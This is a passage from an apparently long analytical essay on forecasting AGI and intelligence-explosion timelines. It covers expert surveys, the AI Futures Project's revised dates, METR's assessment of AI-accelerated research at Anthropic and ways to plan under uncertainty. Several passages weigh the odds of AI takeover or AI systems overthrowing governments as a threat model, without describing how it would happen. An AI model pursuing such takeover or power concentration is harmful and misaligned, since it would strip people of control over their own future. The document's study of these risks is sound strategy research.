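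This makes the dates hard to take seriously. The trend is more credible, because AI Impacts has repeatedly asked the same questions and both answers have moved earlier. Even so, only about 10% of the 19,874 invitations received a reply, and the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies because those companies now publish much less.

Some AI researchers see a more basic problem than wording. They think AGI isn't a single threshold, a view Sarma and colleagues set out. A system may write code like an expert and fail at simple physical reasoning. If AI stays that uneven, they argue, there is no single quantity to track and no agreed way to combine the different abilities. Others reply that "every task at expert level" is a coherent definition that AI hasn't met yet. Progress toward it would still be hard to interpret, because a system that beats people in 80%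 of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

The objection is a good one against asking for the date of AGI, but it matters less for an intelligence explosion, which requires AI to be good at AI research but not necessarily at other work. A superhuman AI researcher is a narrower target, and a practical test for it is whether a company would rather keep its AI systems or the best human researchers. AI abilities are still uneven across the tasks within AI research, but the company's choice settles how to weigh them.

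### What the scores on shorter questions show

Forecasters do get feedback on questions that resolve within a year or two. The website Metaculus, which pools its users' forecasts, has done well on such questions. Its users' forecasts for AGI have been much less steady. According to If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, their combined forecast for its arrival was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. It was still about 2033 in early 2026, under rules that set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI.

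Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI researchers somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but their predictions for six months ahead would have been fairly accurate if given six to eighteen months.

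Forecasters made their biggest errors in mathematics. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize-level problem in about 2054. But in November 2026, a mathematician using Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presented the first results of a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. A quarter of its experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving such a problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. He and most other forecasters were right, though, that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

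People who follow AI closely made better forecasts over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 of them. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
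| Fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Using a computer for simple tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on short-term predictions as those who expected it later, so recent accuracy gives little help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to trust. Two forecasters can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about how soon AI with those scores will lead to automated research.

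The expert panel has the same gap between its short and long forecasts. In spring 2026, its experts and superforecasters predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Yet the experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which each group gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' median moves to the late 2050s.

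The panel's questions also need careful reading because they sometimes ask what most panellists will conclude, since nobody can measure AGI directly. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a 23% figure for rapid AI progress as if it were the experts' own probability of it. The institute reworded the claim after the blogger titotal pointed out the difference, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

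METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a smaller study, came closer to asking about an intelligence explosion. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would progress at three times its usual pace for two years before 2029. The median was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. When told to assume that AI could outdo human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, they gave 20.5% and 18%, so most of their disagreement about the pace was over whether AI would become that capable. They still disagreed widely about the consequences. The median expert gave more than an 18% chance to each of four extreme outcomes, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. The sample of eighteen people is too small for the exact figures to be reliable.

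Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found a similar pattern. Most expected AI to go from assisting with AI development to doing it without people. Their predictions diverged about what would happen after that, a stage nobody has experienced and in which the feedback loop would become strongest.

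Better forecasters may not help predict an intelligence explosion. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but nobody knows how quickly their accuracy declines on unusual ones. About a year earlier, AI did noticeably worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), which are the ones planners most need answered.

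### One group's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has explained its revisions in more detail than most forecasters. The table gives the median forecasts of two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most of these forecasts come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

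| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

When the scenario came out in April 2025, neither of them had a median of 2027. They considered it the most likely year, which can be much earlier than the median. If someone gives 2027 a 15% chance and spreads the rest thinly over the following decades, 2027 is the most likely single year, but it is still unlikely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the authors tried to write down the most likely course of events, then had to fill in details that they thought were individually improbable. Several newspapers later compared the old most likely year with a new median and reported a much bigger delay than there had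 been.

Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the group's computer model and a METR trial that found AI slowed experienced programmers down. In December the group replaced the model, and its forecast date for the full automation of coding became three to five years later, mostly because of the corrections. Lifland then added about a year and a half to the new model's date to allow for undiscovered mistakes. Kokotajlo felt that coding couldn't be more than five years from full automation, but mostly went with the model.

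In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* shortened their estimate of how long the length of tasks AI can complete takes to double, from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, because measurements showed new models completing longer tasks than the group had expected. Kokotajlo also reduced the length of tasks he thought AI must handle to replace programmers from three years to one, a change based on his opinion after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. His median forecast for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

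The group's forecasts changed little in August 2026. It added two ways of predicting when AI would automate coding, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that both gave dates close to the old method's, which made them somewhat more confident.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier after METR's assessment of Anthropic surprised them. They took the assessment to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of at least that much acceleration by November. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August,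 Kokotajlo had given even odds of one before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

The agreement between methods in August was therefore a weak safeguard, though those methods predicted the automation of coding and not the overall pace of research. The new dates have weaknesses too. Simple extrapolations put the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group also reran its old model and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. But those runs were very unlikely under the model, and the group couldn't work out which of the model's assumptions had failed. The figure of 1.7 would also drop to 1.24 at the low end of METR's range for the overall speed-up.

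### Learning from evidence, or guessing?

One can see these swings as good forecasting, since forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes. The authors gave reasons, moved their dates both earlier and later, and never claimed to know the year. A sceptic would answer that a date that moves by several years within twelve months couldn't have contained much information.

The direction of the changes helps to tell the two apart. A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now, so a good series of forecasts shouldn't keep shifting the same way. If anything, the dates should move later as time passes without AI arriving. If AI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years, the median is five years away. If five years then pass without it, the median moves to seven and a half years from the starting point.

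By this standard the large surveys look poor, because their median for AI doing every task has moved earlier in every round since 2016. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. Forecasters who are surprised in the same direction that often are probably reacting too little, though AI may have been surprising each time. Since 2025 the AI Futures Project has done better by this standard.

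In December 2025, according to the AI Futures Project, Lifland gave a 10% chance that coding would be automated before mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would happen after 2085. His median moved by about two years the following April, a small change compared with that range. The revisions were therefore mostly reasonable, but the sceptic is still right that nobody should have planned around the median. Kokotajlo's ranges are narrower and so easier to prove wrong. In August 2026 he gave a 90% chance that AI would automate coding by April 2030.

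Sarma and colleagues similarly rate specific dates as weak evidence, but they consider the general move towards earlier dates robust because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and computer models. These sources are not fully independent, since the forecasters read one another's work and react to the same new AI models. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and could make the same mistakes. Lifland attributes one change to his forecast, in 2024, partly to spending time with people who expected AI sooner.

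### November 2026

The most alarming forecast that month came from Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. He saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people, or someone or something would overthrow the government. Mother Jones notes that this is an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think such risks are more likely years away. The forecast will be hard to score because "a reasonable chance" doesn't specify a probability.

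Zvi Mowshowitz thought the new dates had moved in the right direction but that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%. He thought many people were updating on evidence they should have accepted months earlier, which fits the pattern of reacting too little.

Sceptics gained some evidence on November 18, when OpenAI published research on how much AI was speeding up its work. On a measure similar to METR's, its models' rate of progress had risen only slightly, even though many of its staff were using AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. Sceptics add that recent gains came with enormous increases in money and computing power, which may not continue. One sceptic complained that the METR report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who takes the risk of an explosion very seriously, agreed that the debate urgently needs more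 and better evidence.

OpenAI's result weakens the case for 2027 because the AI Futures Project's revision relied heavily on one company. The result doesn't refute that case, since one company would be enough to start an intelligence explosion, and the pretraining results OpenAI released four days later showed a steep acceleration.

Some forecasts will soon be testable. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that this will be clearly false by the middle of that year. The same article guessed that AI might by then make research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast. By October 2026, Cotra's rough estimate for Anthropic's researchers was already far higher. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 won't resolve until the end of that year. A miss would be only modest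 evidence against it, because an event given a 60% chance should fail to happen two times in five.

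## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

People who want to prepare for an intelligence explosion have to choose their work before anyone knows which forecasts are right. If they were sure it would begin next year, they would drop a five-year project today, but if they expected it in 2045, they might spend the next decade training students. Nobody has good grounds for being sure of the date, so strategy researchers have looked for ways to choose without settling it first.

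### A wide distribution

Toby Ord set out the reasoning in March 2026 in *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. He argued that most people should have a probability distribution wide enough to include both short and long timelines, rather than settling on either. He was forecasting transformative AI that could also take over the world if its goals conflicted with people's. He chose this threshold because it works as a deadline for plans, which will probably be disrupted if they haven't produced results by then.

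Ord's main reason is that informed people still disagree. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030, while Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Anyone with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that people like these see the matter more clearly than they do. This argument is weaker for someone who knows things the others don't, such as an employee who has used an AI company's unreleased models, but most people are not in that position.

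Many individual forecasters also have wide probability distributions. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at nearly everything, but he gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divided this distribution by American presidential term and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later ones. Under this distribution, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

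Ord's median was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years away. That leaves a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives before about 2029 and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century.

Ord warned of two mistakes officials might make on hearing this. They might treat the uncertainty as permission to assume whichever date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Or they might wait for the experts to agree, but he expects the uncertainty to last until the events are under way, when only the crudest responses would be possible.

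### What November 2026 changes

When Wiblin interviewed Toby Ord in July, Ord's median forecast was still 2038, but he couldn't rule out transformative AI arriving within nine months (Wiblin 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). He doesn't seem to have published new dates since METR's assessment of Anthropic came out in November, though he has questioned OpenAI's loss measurements.

One of Ord's reasons for expecting a long wait was that growth in computing power might slow, partly because companies can't keep multiplying their spending. METR saw no serious bottleneck over the next twelve months, but a slowdown could still come later in the decade. Ord also thought that recent gains were concentrated in tasks with checkable answers, and METR's result comes from an index that favours such tasks. Finally, he pointed out that nobody knows how many more kinds of ability AI will need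 after it masters the current benchmarks, and faster progress on those benchmarks leaves that question open. The November evidence is therefore much more informative about how fast AI is improving than about how far it still has to go.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved his timelines for fully automated AI research much earlier but became only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. He considered three links in the feedback loop.

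- Better AI supplies more research labour. He now thinks this link is much stronger than he did, because labour at Anthropic seems to have grown a great deal while AI scores rose by only about two years' worth of progress.
- More labour produces more research overall. The acceleration at Anthropic counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra computers, but a shortage of computing power could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
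- More research produces better AI. He thinks this link is a bit stronger than he did, since some of the acceleration had causes other than AI.

He concluded that progress might or might not keep accelerating after full automation. In either case, he expects AI to improve much faster once it does all the research.

Even the most alarmed forecasters give later dates a substantial probability. According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano gives a 1 in 3 chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Lifland and colleagues, whose revised forecasts are among the earliest, give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

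Strong evidence for early dates doesn't necessarily make a distribution narrow. Suppose someone shared Ord's distribution in March, with a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years. They decide that the November evidence was five times as likely if transformative AI arrives in that period as if it arrives at any later time. By Bayes' rule, the 10% becomes 36%, and their median moves from 2038 to somewhere between 2031 and 2038. But the chance of waiting more than a century only falls from 10% to 7%.

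The factor of five is invented, and a factor of twenty would raise the early probability to 69%. Outsiders have little basis for a factor that large, given Anthropic's redactions and the gap that Naam found between benchmarks and real work. It seems reasonable to move a lot of probability into the next few years, but not most of the probability assigned to the 2030s and 2040s.

### Probability times leverage

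When AI could arrive over a wide range of dates, a project may achieve very little in the most likely period and a great deal in another. The usual rule is therefore to multiply the probability of each arrival period by the project's leverage in that period, then add up the results. Leverage is how much a unit of effort changes the outcome if AI arrives at a particular time.

For example, an urgent project might test safeguards for models that companies are about to release, while a field-building project might train researchers who will do their best work in ten years. The payoffs in this example are invented.

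| Project | AI arrives within 3 years | In 3 to 10 years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent project | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Field-building | 1 | 4 | 10 |

If the three periods have probabilities of 20%, 35% and 45%, the urgent project is worth 0.2 × 6 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.45 × 1 = 2.7. The same calculation gives 6.1 for field-building.

| Probabilities | Urgent project | Field-building |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 35%, 45% | 2.7 | 6.1 |
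| 40%, 35%, 25% | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 4.9 | 2.5 |

In the middle row, AI is more likely to arrive within three years than in either later period, but field-building is still the better choice because its payoff in the last period is so large. If the probabilities of the two later periods keep the same ratio as in the first row, the urgent project becomes the better choice once the chance of arrival within three years passes about 52%.

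Ord's shortcut for projects that achieve nothing until they are finished is to reduce their value by the chance that transformative AI comes first. In March he estimated that a book needs about five years to have much influence, and he gave a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI would come sooner, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If that chance were 50%, the book would keep half its value, and it would still be the better choice for someone whose next best option was worth less than half the book's full value.

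Ord supports this with examples from his own career. In 2009 he and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. He later hesitated to write his book *The Precipice* because he feared that AI was too close, and is now glad that he wrote it. These examples show that someone can overestimate the risk of running out of time, but because both projects succeeded, they can't show how often slow projects work out.

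### The early papers on timing

In a 2014 paper, Ord had already asked which kinds of work to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) are more valuable early and which are more valuable late. People see distant problems less clearly, so work done just before a danger arrives is usually better aimed. But it helps to choose a direction early, and skills and recruits gained early have more time to be useful. Some work also has to happen in sequence, so hiring more people at the last moment can't speed it up much. Ord recommended that people spend more of the next decade choosing directions, improving their skills and expanding the field.

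Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added uncertainty about the deadline. He compared safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. He argued that if people have very little idea how hard a problem is, each doubling of total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra year of work is then worth half as much when twice as much work will be done anyway. This favours work on early scenarios, because fewer people will have had time to help.

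His first model multiplies three ratios, each comparing the early scenario with the later one. He took the medians of estimates from a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

- AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later.
- Work done in 2015 was 1.5 times as well aimed at the early problem, because people could see it more clearly.
- The later problem would receive 10 times as much work in total, so an extra year would make 10 times as much difference to the early one.

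The product is 3.3, so work on the early problem was about three times as valuable, even though AI was thought to be much more likely to come later.

That model assumes that today's work has no effect on how many people join in later. Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes a very strong effect, in which someone who adds 1% to all the work done so far also adds 1% to the total at every later date. The comparison then depends on how much work people had already done on each problem, and the median estimate was three times as much on the later one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable in this model. He thought the truth lay between the two models.

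The ratio of 0.22 implies about an 18% chance that AI would arrive by 2035, given that it would arrive within 70 years. Many forecasters would now put that chance much higher. If the odds were even and everything else were unchanged, both models would favour the early problem, by 15 to 1 and 3 to 1 respectively. But many more people work on early scenarios now than in 2015, so the other ratios have probably changed too.

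Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people avoid early scenarios because, if AI has a small chance of coming soon, anyone who spends twenty years preparing for it will probably look foolish afterwards. In Wiblin's interview, Ord was more concerned about the opposite fear, that AI will make years of patient work obsolete and leave somebody feeling like a "chump". Either fear may keep people from work that is a good bet, because they can easily imagine it being wasted.

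### Does effort count for more if AI comes early?

One argument for concentrating on early arrival is that each person now working on AI risk would matter more. If companies fully automated AI research in 2027, governments would have done little to prepare, and today's few specialists would have done most of the work on the risks. A second argument is that an AI takeover is probably more likely in a rushed transition, so there is more risk for them to reduce.

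Concrete plans are also easier to make for 2027, because people know which companies and officials would be involved. Ord notes that by 2035 a financial crash may have wiped out today's leading AI companies and China may be making its own advanced chips. Nine years before his essay, nobody had built a large language model of the modern kind.

Advocates of early work add that people who prepare for AI to arrive in 2027 can still begin a longer project in 2028 if it hasn't. If they begin the longer project now and AI arrives in 2027, it will be too late to prepare for it.

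Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) accepts that early scenarios are more neglected and probably riskier. But it points out that the benefit of preventing a takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without one, and how good that future would be may also depend on the arrival date.

Its two authors each estimated this quantity for three dates by which AI research might be fully automated. Each estimate is the product of four probabilities. For 2027, one author gave a 76% chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power, 97% of avoiding other catastrophes, 57% of giving power to enough people with good values, and 50% of avoiding serious mistakes in how those people develop their values and bargain with others. These multiply to 0.21.

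| AI research fully automated by the end of | One author | The other author |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The authors' estimates of how good the future is likely to be in the 2027 case differ by about a factor of five, but they agree that 2035 is the best of the three dates. They estimate that the future is worth 29% or 54% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, depending on the author. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

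Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage this, so they should favour early scenarios. Funders probably can't, because few projects could make good use of tens of billions of dollars by 2027, so Forethought suggests they focus on scenarios closer to 2035. Other work aims to improve the future if no takeover happens, for instance by preventing coups that rely on AI. Forethought tentatively recommends that people doing this work plan for dates more than ten years away, because it helps only if humanity avoids a takeover, which is more likely with more time to prepare.

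The distinction between researchers and funders is convincing, but the numbers are not. The authors say 2027 could easily have ranked first if they had made their estimates on another day. The low figures for 2045 depend mainly on the assumption that China is more likely to lead by then, and on their view that Chinese dominance would carry about a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power. A reader who disagrees about Chinese politics would get a different ranking. The note also predates the November evidence, though that evidence mostly affects how likely each date is.

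Its answer to the switching argument is stronger, because some long-range work loses value if it is delayed. A research field that takes ten years to mature would be ready in 2036 if somebody founded it now, but only in 2039 if they spent three years on urgent work first. If AI arrived in 2037, the delayed field would have lost most of its value. Planning to switch later is therefore a poor way to build institutions, though it is sensible for a researcher who can change topics in a few weeks.

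Growth in the number of AI safety workers affects both sides of the dispute. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, from which much of the field comes, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, the community would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. Early recruits would have helped produce that growth, but each person's direct work would be a smaller share of the total.

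### One person's choice and a whole community's

One person can rarely prepare well for every possible arrival date, so Ord recommends that people specialise while governments and the wider community make sure that somebody is working on each plausible period. In a later version of his volcano example, experts disagree over whether the eruption is one year away or ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, which would take years, but a different official can be in charge of that.

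What people should work on depends on their position as much as on their forecast. An engineer already working on safety at a leading AI company can achieve something this year, while a sixteen-year-old mostly can't, so the two could agree on every probability and still be right to make different choices. For funders, Forethought gives the example of detailed safety plans that use existing techniques, which are most valuable if advanced AI arrives soon. Outreach to students, support for politicians at the start of their careers, and a stronger AI safety field in China are more valuable if it arrives later.

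Diminishing returns also make the best division of a community less extreme than one person's best choice. Suppose a hundred people split between the urgent project and field-building, and the value of an extra person is inversely proportional to the number already on that project, as in Cotton-Barratt's first model. The best division is where the next person would be equally useful on either project. With the values of 2.7 and 6.1 from the first row of probabilities, about 31 people should take the urgent project and 69 should do field-building. With 4.9 and 2.5, from the last row, the split is about 66 and 34. Between these two cases, the community should move 35 of its hundred people, while someone choosing only the more valuable project would switch completely.

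A person should therefore consider what everyone else is doing. If ninety of the hundred had already joined the urgent project, the next person would do more good in field-building in either case. Ord thinks governments pay far too little attention to early arrival, while people working on AI safety may already be betting on it too heavily. He concedes that this is an impression, since nobody has a full picture of what the field is working on. He also formed that impression before November, and the share of effort that should go to urgent work has probably risen since.

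### When the probabilities are arbitrary

The method works well when people roughly agree on the probabilities, or when one option is best across all their estimates. Many choices about AI meet neither condition. In the invented example, the best option changes when the chance of arrival within three years passes about 52%. Ord gave about 10% in March, and the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. These are forecasts of different events, but informed people clearly fall on both sides of 52%.

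Averaging their forecasts doesn't settle the choice between projects, because the result depends on how the forecasts are weighted. If one forecaster gives arrival within three years a 10% chance and another gives it 70%, an equal average is 40%, which favors field-building. If the second forecaster gets three times as much weight as the first, the average is 55%, which favors the urgent project. Someone has to choose the weights, just as someone has to choose a reference class, and neither forecaster has a long record on similar questions to guide that choice.

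In Cotton-Barratt's survey, the lowest estimate for each ratio in his first model makes work on the early problem about 0.12 times as valuable as work on the later one, while the highest estimates make it 153 times as valuable. These are extreme combinations, but he noted that replacing one person's estimates with another's could be enough to reverse the conclusion.

The periods can also be ambiguous. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gave even odds that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He gave only even odds that it would be doing half of them within ten years of becoming able to. A plan to prevent a takeover has to be ready for the earlier event, while a plan for mass unemployment might not be needed until the later one. Someone who uses the same date for both plans could get one of them badly wrong.

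The rule also assumes that people can't change the date, but a deliberate slowdown would make later dates more likely. In the invented example, moving ten percentage points of probability from the earliest period to the latest raises the value of field-building from 6.1 to 7.0. A project that delays AI can therefore make other people's projects more valuable, and comparing projects one at a time would leave out this effect.

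When probabilities are this uncertain, the calculation is most useful for finding the judgement that a decision depends on. If an organisation's choice would change at a probability of 52%, it can ask whether it has any real reason to put the probability above or below that figure. If it doesn't, reporting an expected value to one decimal place would make its guess seem more precise than it is.

thezvi proposed a simpler test in November, which requires only that early and late arrival both have a serious chance. A plan is bad if it assumes that nothing crucial will happen in 2027, and it is also bad if it relies on everything happening in 2027 and has no fallback. Many plans fail this test whatever the exact probabilities are. Robust decision-making extends the same idea by looking for plans that do acceptably well under many different sets of probabilities.

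## Plans that respond to evidence instead of a date

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision-making for problems like water supply, where planners have to commit to a plan for decades and experts disagree about the climate. Lempert's team start with a plan and look for the conditions that would make it fail, whereas planners usually settle the probabilities first and then look for the best plan.

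### Testing a plan against many futures

1. The planners write down a plan and everything uncertain that could affect it.
2. They use a computer model to work out how the plan does in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of the uncertain quantities.
3. They look for what the bad results have in common. A water plan might fail only when a long drought coincides with fast population growth.
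4. They change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again.

The planners use probabilities at the end, to work out how likely the remaining bad conditions would have to be for a different plan to be better. The 52% threshold for choosing between the urgent project and field-building was a small example.

One way to compare plans is by regret, the gap between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best available plan would have achieved in that future. The table uses the same invented payoffs as before and adds a mixed plan, which puts a third of the money into the urgent project and two-thirds into field-building.

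| Plan | Regret if AI arrives within 3 years | In 3 to 10 years | Later | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All urgent | 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| All field-building | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 3.3 |

The mixed plan never has the highest expected value, whatever the probabilities, because its value always lies between those of the other two plans. But it has the lowest maximum regret of the three, because it is never very far behind the best plan.

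A drawback of ranking plans by regret is that the ranking can change when somebody adds an option that nobody ends up choosing. Suppose the list also includes an emergency campaign worth 12 if AI arrives within three years and nothing otherwise. Every other plan's regret in the first column then rises by 6. The largest regrets become 9 for the urgent project, 11 for field-building, 9.3 for the mixed plan and 10 for the campaign, so the urgent project now ranks first.

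The lack of a good model is a bigger problem for AI. A water agency can check a model of its reservoirs against decades of records, but nobody has a tested model of how much a year of safety research would change the outcome of an intelligence explosion. Robust decision-making lets people proceed without agreeing on a forecast, but they still need to agree roughly on what each plan would achieve.

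### Scenario planning

Planners without such a model can still use scenarios, which are detailed, consistent accounts of how the future might go. The writer of a scenario claims only that events could go that way and that it would matter if they did, whereas a prediction is a claim about what will probably happen, which other people can check later. Planners often write several scenarios that contradict one another, and none has to happen for the exercise to be useful.

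Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for AI that automates research in the late 2020s the way defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. Preparing for the harder cases often produces tools that also help in the easier ones. Sarma and colleagues also warn against building plans around whichever future seems most comfortable.

Scenarios don't show how much to spend on each possibility, and a vivid one can draw attention away from the rest. Each added detail tends to make a story more convincing but less likely. Expectations can also change what happens. Moore's law began as an observation about chips and became a schedule that chip-makers worked to keep. A widely read scenario about a race to superintelligence might likewise encourage companies to race.

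### Committing in advance

A trigger is a commitment to act when a measurement crosses a set threshold. It lets people who disagree about dates agree on an action. Someone who expects automated AI research in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2045 can both promise to take precautions when it arrives, and the second person expects the promise to require nothing of them for years.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise any plan based on long timelines once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Some policies don't need such a trigger. Governments can fund innovation whatever the timeline and adjust employment policy as effects on jobs appear.

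Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, the threshold has two parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to growth in computing power or other inputs.

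In the filing for its November 2026 stock market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's assessment that week, Cotra concluded that the company had already crossed it.

Her reading is reasonable, but the evidence leaves some doubt. METR's estimate of 1.9 has a margin of error that extends well below 2. The policy also compares current progress with the fastest earlier rate, while METR warned that its comparison period may have been unusually slow. In support of her reading, the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has seen, and it requires only that AI be a plausible cause.

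Anthropic's chief executive had already described something very similar in public in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Yet the later filing put the crossing of the threshold in the future. The trigger is too vague to act on if people can agree on what is happening and still disagree about whether it meets the threshold.

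Another weakness is that the same company judges whether it has reached the threshold, has to act if it has, and can rewrite the policy. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model under its third-level protections without fully keeping that promise. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original commitment. It also pointed out that its policy defined the capabilities that would require ASL-4, although the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised were missing.

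Frequent revision can also be a strength. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares commitments like these to an early product that a company releases with known flaws and then improves. He suggests that critics should focus less on missing rigour and more on how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the open questions. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is revising its commitments because it has learned something or because it wants to back out of them. This would be easier if someone independent had to approve each change.

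### Waiting for an alarm

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event will persuade everyone that it is time to act. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

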